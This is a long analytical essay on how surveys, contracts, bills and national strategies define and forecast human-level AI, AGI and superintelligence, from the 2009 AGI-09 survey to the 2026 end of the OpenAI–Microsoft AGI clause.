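*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, about when AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds, pass a Turing test, do Nobel-quality research and surpass people altogether. The even-odds dates were 2030 for the school exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the research.

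The same participants expected AI to do a Nobel laureate's science 15 years after it could do a child's schoolwork. Funding made less difference, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The dates moved by only a few years when participants imagined $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion, because of a typo on some forms).

The forecasts are more uncertain than the medians alone suggest. Participants put the chance of AI passing the Turing test at 10% by 2020 and 90% only by 2075, a far wider range than the gaps between the median dates for different milestones. They hardly agreed on the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, 2029, is 11 years earlier than the participants' median, so forecasters can differ by a decade even about a milestone with the same name.

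*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a popular article about the survey, asks when there will be machines "as smart as we are, or smarter". This combines two milestones that the questionnaire treated separately.

In their 2012–2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "human-level intelligence" because they found it elusive and expected some experts to object. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), for a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. In hindsight, the two thought they should have explained "most" too, since it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do.

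The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The average date for a 50% chance was 2081, 41 years later than the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people chose very late ones.

Respondents then estimated how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within 2 years and within 30 years. The median estimates were 10% and 75%. These answers give one group's estimate of the time between the two ability senses of "strong AI", human-level intelligence and intelligence beyond the human level. If HLMI arrived in 2040, the median estimate would put the chance of superintelligence by 2070 at 75%.

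These results depend heavily on who answered. Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts and that the largest group, 72 people, came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, a specialised part of the field.

| Group | Replies | Even odds of HLMI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
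|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 50% |

The objection changes the forecast for HLMI by about ten years, but it matters much more for superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect the step from HLMI to superintelligence to take less than 30 years, but the median estimate among the most cited authors was only a 50% chance of this.

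A later survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), varied how much human work a machine must be able to do. It asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median forecast gave even odds that AI would be able to automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. "Nearly all human work" could describe either threshold, although the forecasts are 25 years apart.

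Those dates should differ, because automating 99% of tasks is harder than automating 90%. But people who see both thresholds on one form know the higher one has to come later, and may spread out their answers for that reason. Asking each random group about only one threshold avoids this problem.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also used random groups in its surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. It kept the term HLMI but redefined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that did most jobs exactly as well as a typical worker would be HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's survey but not in these. The new definition is close to the beyond-human sense of "strong AI", since machines must beat human workers at every task, but it also requires them to be cheaper. HLMI dates from surveys that use different definitions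 are therefore not directly comparable.

Other respondents received a question about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 round. The 2023 respondents had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% of the people contacted took part. The question about tasks was answered by 1,714 respondents and the question about occupations by 774. The dates below come from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and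 colleagues, who recalculated some earlier figures.

| Survey | Respondents in total | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. No respondent had to notice the conflict, because, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations.

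The gap is just as large in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. Among respondents asked for the chance of success within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference can't explain much by itself. For it to lower a 30% chance to 2%, the other group would have to believe that a major disruption within 20 years was more than 90% likely.

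The order of the questions may explain the later dates better. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought of a very hard case may well choose a later date. Respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its most striking progress.

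People may also have misread the question. "Occupation" might bring physical work to mind more than "task" does, or make people think about when employers would actually replace their staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the second mistake. It says that full automation requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question asks only about capability. Language models drafted most of the report, but the researchers who checked and revised it did not correct this mistake, so busy respondents could have made it too.

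No one has tested these explanations separately. Randomly assigned groups gave very different dates for the two sets of questions, but this doesn't show that the words "task" and "occupation" are responsible, because the sets also differ in their instructions and preceding questions. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same introduction and change only "task" to "occupation".

Another sign that the dates are unstable is that they contradict each other. The aggregate forecast for HLMI was 24 years away, but the same survey's forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away. HLMI covers every task, including this one, so it cannot arrive first.

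Forecasts also vary with the format of the question, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The first format put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The survey also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Their answers implied a median of 19 more years. This is closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because HLMI requires the slowest areas to reach human level as well as the typical one.

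Adamczewski treats the two questions as framings of one question and combines the answers, which gives even odds by 2073. He does this because readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for tasks. Of seven articles he found that quoted either result, six gave only that date and one gave both. A combined figure would correct that bias, but 2073 falls between two sets of answers that barely overlap. Adamczewski also found that, for the years 2080 and 2100, many respondents thought the full automation of occupations almost impossible and many others thought it almost certain. It seems safer to quote both dates with their definitions.

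The surveys are more useful for measuring the effect of time, because their definitions stayed the same between rounds. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's launch, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple programs, moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents seem to have changed their minds far more about the broad milestones than about the specific tasks a machine would have to do to reach them.

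In October 2025, Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentioned a fourth round, conducted in 2024, with results "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

### Two forecasts from 2026

More recent forecasts are even further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey it ran between 20 April and 11 May. The post defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks involved. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour, so it could qualify before it was cheap enough to replace anyone.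 A footnote in the post sets a different standard, "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median answer to the first question was 80%. For the second, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Because these dates are conditional, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%), and their even-odds date moves to the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but reporting only that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition and makes the forecast sound more confident than it was.

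The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its forecasts on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The post also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

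All six authors think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

| Forecast | Who answered, and when | Milestone | Even odds by | Different milestones or wordings within one sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | 21 conference participants, 2009 | School exam; Turing test; Nobel-quality research | 2030; 2040; 2045 | Yes, the same people |
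| Müller and Bostrom | 170 people from four groups, 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | Only for the further step to superintelligence |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | People at three AI conferences, 2018 | 90% of paid human tasks; 99% of them | About 2043; about 2068 | Yes, the same people |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | Yes, random groups |
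| Grace and colleagues | 774 AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 | Yes, random groups |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, spring 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | No |
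| Lifland and colleagues | Six authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Yes, the same people |
| Lifland and colleagues | Six authors, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Yes, the same people |

The AI Futures Project gives a date some twenty years earlier than the one from the institute's panel, although the difference in definitions should push the dates the other way. The AI Futures Project is forecasting AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks, as the panel's definition requires. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of the easier milestone by 2039.

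The institute adds conditions that the AI Futures Project leaves out. A company might build such a system but not sell it, or find that it cost ten times as much as a worker, and the panel would need time to agree that it counted. These conditions could account for a delay of a few years, and the possibility of a deliberate slowdown could add more, but they seem unlikely to account for twenty years.

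Timing also matters, because the panel answered months before METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and that estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. It made a large difference to the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, even though he kept the same definition. In August he had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance before 2029, so by November his even-odds date had moved one to two years earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his date for a lesser milestone, an AI that replaces a company's human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

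The institute's panel might react more strongly or hardly at all. AI researchers moved their HLMI date by 13 years in about one year, but the panel's experts raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The panel's experts had also expected the best AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

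The choice of forecasters probably explains the largest part of the remaining gap. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, twenty years before AGI. The AI Futures Project expects AI that is good at software to take over AI research and then improve quickly at everything else. Measuring how much this disagreement contributes to the gap would require asking the panel about the AI Futures Project's milestones, or asking the AI Futures Project forecasters the panel's question, at the same time and under the same conditions.

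The choice of milestone also matters less to forecasters who expect fast progress. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a one in four chance that superintelligence would not arrive within 30 years of HLMI, while Lifland and colleagues think the two milestones may be only months apart.

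## Whether newer terms and official definitions removed the ambiguity

Like forecasters, most companies and lawmakers avoid the phrase "strong AI" and write about artificial general intelligence, transformative AI or superintelligence instead. Applying each newer term to two machines, one that only matches human intelligence and one that far exceeds it, shows whether the term is any clearer. Most either cover both machines, so a reader still can't tell which to expect, or separate them at a point that their names don't suggest.

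### Artificial general intelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud is the first person known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence". In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, he applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could do the thinking in almost any industrial or military operation. The term therefore included superhuman machines from its first known use. Gubrud was worried about arms races, and an army that replaced its planners and engineers with machines would alarm neighbouring countries whether the machines matched or surpassed the people they replaced.

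Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, got it from Shane Legg, not from Gubrud. Legg, a former colleague who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it around 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of research papers. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) describes AGI as his own name for what others "have sometimes called 'Strong AI'". He says he is building AGIs with general capability "at the human level and beyond", and he writes of "human-level AGI" and "radically superhuman AGI". If AGI meant AI at the human level, "human-level AGI" would be redundant and "superhuman AGI" a contradiction. Goertzel uses AGI to refer to the breadth of a machine's abilities and adds an adjective when the level matters.

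Newer terms have not removed the ambiguity. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. They define AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, which sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. They list seven predictions for when "AGI" will arrive, ranging from 2026–2027 (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic) to 2040 or later (LeCun).

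El Louadi and Ben Romdhane suspect that the spread in predicted dates partly reflects disagreement about definitions, and they are surely right. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called AGI an imprecise term and wrote instead about "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. LeCun doesn't think general intelligence exists. Listing their dates in one column wrongly suggests that they disagree about when the same machine will arrive.

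The missing adjective matters less to Goertzel than to most people because he expects the gap between a human-level machine and a world-changing Singularity to be much shorter than the 16 years in Kurzweil's timetable.

### Effects and levels

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns AI's effect on the world and deliberately leaves its level of intelligence open. Narrow systems that together designed drugs, ran factories and managed power grids might qualify, even if none of them had general intelligence. A superintelligence would not qualify if it stayed in a laboratory and nobody used its discoveries.

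This is an improvement for anyone who mainly cares about consequences, but people may recognise transformative AI only afterwards. Historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began, and a government that wanted to regulate transformative AI in advance would need some other way to identify it. Forecasters have the same difficulty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the term in their survey's title, but the thresholds they asked about were shares of paid human tasks that machines could do, which again define AI by its ability.

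In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, took the opposite approach in *Levels of AGI* by keeping the term and defining levels of it. Their scheme rates performance separately from breadth, so a narrow system can rank above a general one in performance.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
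| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A system receives the highest level it reaches, so "Competent AGI" covers machines from the 50th percentile up to the 90th, and a machine that outperforms everyone belongs at a higher level. This is a workable version of the "approximately" reading. It also allows for uneven abilities, because a system has to reach a level only on most tasks and may be far better at some of them. However, this is another definition that leaves "most" undefined, and a machine could be a Competent AGI and still fail at a task that nearly every adult finds easy.

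Morris and colleagues thought that the Competent level best matched what earlier writers had meant by AGI. But their scheme counts all five of its general levels as kinds of AGI, from a 2023 chatbot to a superintelligence. "Competent AGI by 2030" is therefore a much clearer forecast than "strong AI by 2030", but under their scheme "AGI by 2030" had already been met in 2023, because chatbots of that year qualify.

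### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition falls between the two ability senses of "strong AI". An autonomous machine that equalled people at every job would be human-level but not AGI, because it would not outperform them. One that outperformed people at 60% of economically valuable work but did the rest badly would be AGI, though it would neither match people at every ability nor surpass them at everything. A superintelligence would also qualify as AGI.

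The charter doesn't say how to measure "most". Suppose that office work accounts for 60% of a country's wages but only 45% of its working hours. A machine that outperformed people at all office work and at nothing else would be AGI by wages but not by hours. The economic value of different kinds of work also changes as machines improve. If machine translation became almost free, employers would spend little on translation, and it would make up less of the work that a machine had to do better than people. Measured by spending, economically valuable work would increasingly consist of tasks that machines still did badly.

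Such questions had financial consequences. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner. Willison (2026), a software developer, explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. He points out that a contract like that needs a more concrete definition than the charter's wording.

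In December 2024, The Information reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison asks whether AGI had come to mean whatever could make $100 billion. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to a requirement much like the one in OpenAI's charter. If that is right, a narrow product would not have counted as AGI however profitable it was, because it would also have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

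The test could still have excluded a very intelligent machine. If OpenAI and four rivals built equally good superintelligent systems in the same year, competition might push prices so low that none of them could make $100 billion. OpenAI's system would then fail the test for AGI despite being superintelligent. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors, who would presumably not want Microsoft's rights to end before OpenAI could pay them what it owed.

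Matt Levine, a financial columnist, had joked about the arrangement in 2023. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI builds "a benign, carefully governed artificial superintelligence", writes its wailing investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity. The clause itself required only AGI, not superintelligence.

Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement on 28 October of that year. Until then, the public knew of no outside judge. Now, if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Several things depended on AGI:

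- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to host OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which was a good reason to have a panel. But the panel's task began only when OpenAI declared AGI, so even a machine that surpassed everyone at everything would not have triggered the clause without a declaration. Microsoft's announcement also did not define AGI. In a joint statement the following February, the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

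The clause ended before the panel settled the matter in public. Large sums had depended on a definition of AGI for years, but the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April uses dates instead. OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, runs through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

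### Bills and statements about superintelligence

"Superintelligence" should be the clearest of these terms, since nobody would expect it to cover a machine that only equals people. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. "All humans" might mean each person separately or everyone working together, but both readings exclude a machine that only equals people.

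Some American lawmakers use the word "superintelligence" differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. To count as artificial superintelligence under the bill, a system must have all of several listed characteristics, or be easy to modify to have them. One is the ability to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments. Another is the ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", which a machine that only matches people can meet.

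*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and it defines the term more broadly. Its definition also uses the phrase "match or exceed", but only across "a broad range of domains or tasks" instead of most of them. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, however it performs at anything else.

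If Chen and colleagues are right that language models already have general intelligence at the human level, a court could conclude that the Sanders and Casar ban covers products already on sale, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* clearly would not cover. Someone who supported both as ways to "ban superintelligence" would be supporting two very different policies.

Lawmakers could reasonably draw the line at the human level, because if a human-level machine could become superhuman within a year, a ban on superhuman machines alone might take effect too late. Speed limits leave a similar margin below the speed at which drivers would lose control. But lawmakers who want this margin could say that they are stopping development at the human level, rather than call human-level machines superhuman, and let the public decide whether the margin is worth its drawbacks.

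### "Strong artificial intelligence" in Russian policy

Russia's government still uses the older phrase. Its national AI strategy, set out in the President of the Russian Federation's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), treats strong AI and artificial general intelligence as the same thing. It contrasts them with weak AI, which can solve only highly specialised problems. It describes strong AI as able, "like a person", to handle many kinds of problem, and also "to think", interact with others and adapt to changing circumstances. The comparison with a person suggests the human-level sense, but "to think" also suggests something of Searle's sense.

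Vladimir Putin amended the strategy by decree on 15 February 2024. According to DataGuidance's *Russia*, a summary from a legal information service, strong artificial intelligence was among the terms that the decree newly defined. Arkhiereev (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence: Its Concept and Characteristics*, a Russian law article, quotes the new definition, which in English describes strong AI as a type of AI that can "perform various tasks, interact with humans and independently (without human participation) adapt" to changing conditions. This definition omits "like a person" and "to think", and distinguishes strong AI from other AI by its range and independence. The human level appears instead in the strategy's definition of AI in general, which requires results on specific tasks to be comparable to human results or better. As a type of AI, strong AI presumably has to meet that standard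 too, so the definition covers machines at the human level and above it.

Ten months later, Putin used the phrase in another sense at a Moscow conference hosted by Sber, a bank that also makes AI products. According to the transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (President of Russia, 2024), he said that many experts expect progress in reasoning to lead to strong artificial intelligence, which he explained as "technologies that will surpass humans in key activities". This explanation excludes a machine that only equals people, which could count as strong AI under the decree he had signed.

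Arkhiereev cites a rule that each legal term should have a definition and a single meaning within the language of the law. The 2024 amendment defined strong AI, but people, including the president who signed the decree, can still use the phrase to mean something else in other contexts.

| Definition | Does a machine that only equals people qualify? | Does a machine far above people qualify? |
|---|---|---|
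| Gubrud's advanced AGI, 1997 | Yes | Yes |
| Goertzel's AGI | Yes | Yes |
| Transformative AI | Only if its effects are large enough | Only if its effects are large enough |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | Yes, if it equals a typical skilled adult | No, it belongs to a higher level |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Yes |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit test | No | Only if it could also make about $100 billion |
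| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's artificial superintelligence | Yes, with the other listed characteristics | Yes, with the other listed characteristics |
| Sanders and Casar's artificial superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Russian strategy as amended in 2024 | Yes, if it can adapt on its own | Yes, if it can adapt on its own |
| Putin's explanation, December 2024 | No | Yes |

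The table covers machines with broad abilities that can work on their own. Even so, two definitions of "superintelligence" include a machine that only equals people, while OpenAI's definition of "general intelligence" excludes it, which is the opposite of what the names suggest in all three cases.

### Why loose terms last

Loose terms are useful to the people who use them. A researcher who wants to understand the mind, a company that wants to sell office software and an investor who hopes for a machine that can invent anything can all say they are working towards AGI, go to the same conferences and finance the same laboratory. Some of them might leave if they had to agree on a definition first.

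Microsoft describes its partnership with OpenAI as a shared vision going back to 2019. For much of that time, their contract meant that the arrival of AGI would benefit one company at the other's expense. An exact definition in 2019 would have forced them to argue about this before they had any products to sell. OpenAI said at the time that its research needed a great deal of capital. Capital is probably easier to raise for a goal that each investor can picture in their own way, though it is hard to know how much any of them relied on the term "AGI".

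The more impressive sense also attracts more publicity. "A global race to create strong artificial intelligence" sounds better at a conference if the term means a machine that surpasses people than if it means software that can switch between tasks.

A clear account of superintelligence can also bring different people together. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has one of the clearest in the table, and its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement leaves other things undefined, notably how much agreement among scientists would count as a consensus. People with little in common could sign it without settling that, since the prohibition would come first.

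### Can researchers share a goal they define differently?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that vague goals do harm. They describe several traps, including the illusion of consensus, which is the false impression that people who share a term share a goal, and the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks scientific, engineering or social merit. OpenAI's charter is one of their examples of the goal lottery, because it turns a complicated question about what AI should be for into one about economic value. Raising a child well or keeping a neighbour company may matter more than much paid work, but a machine could count as AGI under the charter without being able to help with either.

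Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also write of "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later. Researchers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is supposed to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many kinds of task, handling many kinds of data, being trainable for any task, and doing well on material unlike anything in the training data. A model could be general in one of these ways and not in another. If a paper claims "a step towards AGI" without choosing among them, no experiment could disprove the claim.

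Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that researchers often make progress without agreeing on what they are studying. Doctors disagree about what health is, yet medicine has greatly improved people's health. AI researchers never agreed on a definition of intelligence, but they still got from ELIZA to models that judges often take for people. A contested goal may even help, because groups that define it differently will try different methods, and some of those methods will work.

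Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this. They note that privacy and fairness are contested concepts too, and they cite an argument that disagreement about privacy is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology and society change. But they oppose hiding such disagreement, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding this by calling for open investigation of how definitions of AGI differ.

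The medical comparison supports both sides. Doctors can do without a definition of health because they can check narrower goals, such as lowering a patient's blood pressure or curing an infection. A trial that reported only that its drug was "a step towards health" would be of little use. The reply therefore justifies keeping AGI as a loose name for a broad ambition, but people still need to say what a particular system, forecast or contract is about, which is most of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for.

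Their own alternative is weaker. They would prefer many specific goals to a single one, but suggest that if the field needs a unifying goal, it could be "supporting and benefiting human beings". People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, and every AI company would claim to have this goal.

### What clearer language would cost

One remedy is to replace the term with a measurable threshold, but the easiest things to measure are not intelligence. The contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft illustrate this problem with two measures, a profit of $100 billion and computing power. Under the 2025 agreement, compute thresholds would apply to the models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. An auditor can check how much computing went into a model, but as algorithms improve, the same amount produces a more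 capable model, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability over time.

A threshold based on test scores, such as scores on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed, comes closer to measuring ability. But once payments or legal permissions depend on a score, companies have a strong reason to train for the test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that researchers already chase top benchmark scores for reputation and money, even when test questions have leaked into the training data. They doubt that tests designed to make this harder, such as ARC, do more good than harm, because researchers chase high scores on those too, with more press coverage. A threshold with real consequences would need secret questions, a trusted examiner, regular revision and funding for all three.

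Dropping the term is easier, and the two companies did so in April 2026. The date that replaced it, 2032, is unambiguous, but it can't serve the AGI clause's original purpose. In 2019 OpenAI meant to license only what it built before AGI, and to keep anything more powerful out of an ordinary commercial deal. Microsoft's new licence covers the models and products that OpenAI makes through 2032, however capable they become.

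Writers on forecasts and policy could drop "strong AI" with little loss, because other terms have largely replaced it there. Philosophers would lose more, because no other name for Searle's thesis is as widely recognised. Dropping the term also doesn't help if its replacement is just as vague. As Goertzel had hoped, most readers do not associate "AGI" with Searle's thesis, but it is still unclear whether the term means human-level intelligence or intelligence beyond the human level.

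The remaining option is to define the term whenever it matters. A usable definition must specify which people the machine is compared with, how many tasks it must do as well as they can, and whether a machine far above them counts. One sentence can cover all three: "By strong AI I mean a machine at least as good as a typical professional at every kind of desk work, including any machine that is much better." A writer interested in only one side of the human level can change the last few words.

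This takes some space and makes the writing less elegant, and results become harder to compare if everyone writes a different definition, as happened with HLMI. Definitions also tend to disappear when other people repeat a claim, as they did in press coverage of the 2023 survey of AI researchers. But if the original includes a definition, a reader who sees "strong AI by 2040" in a headline can still look up what the forecaster was predicting.
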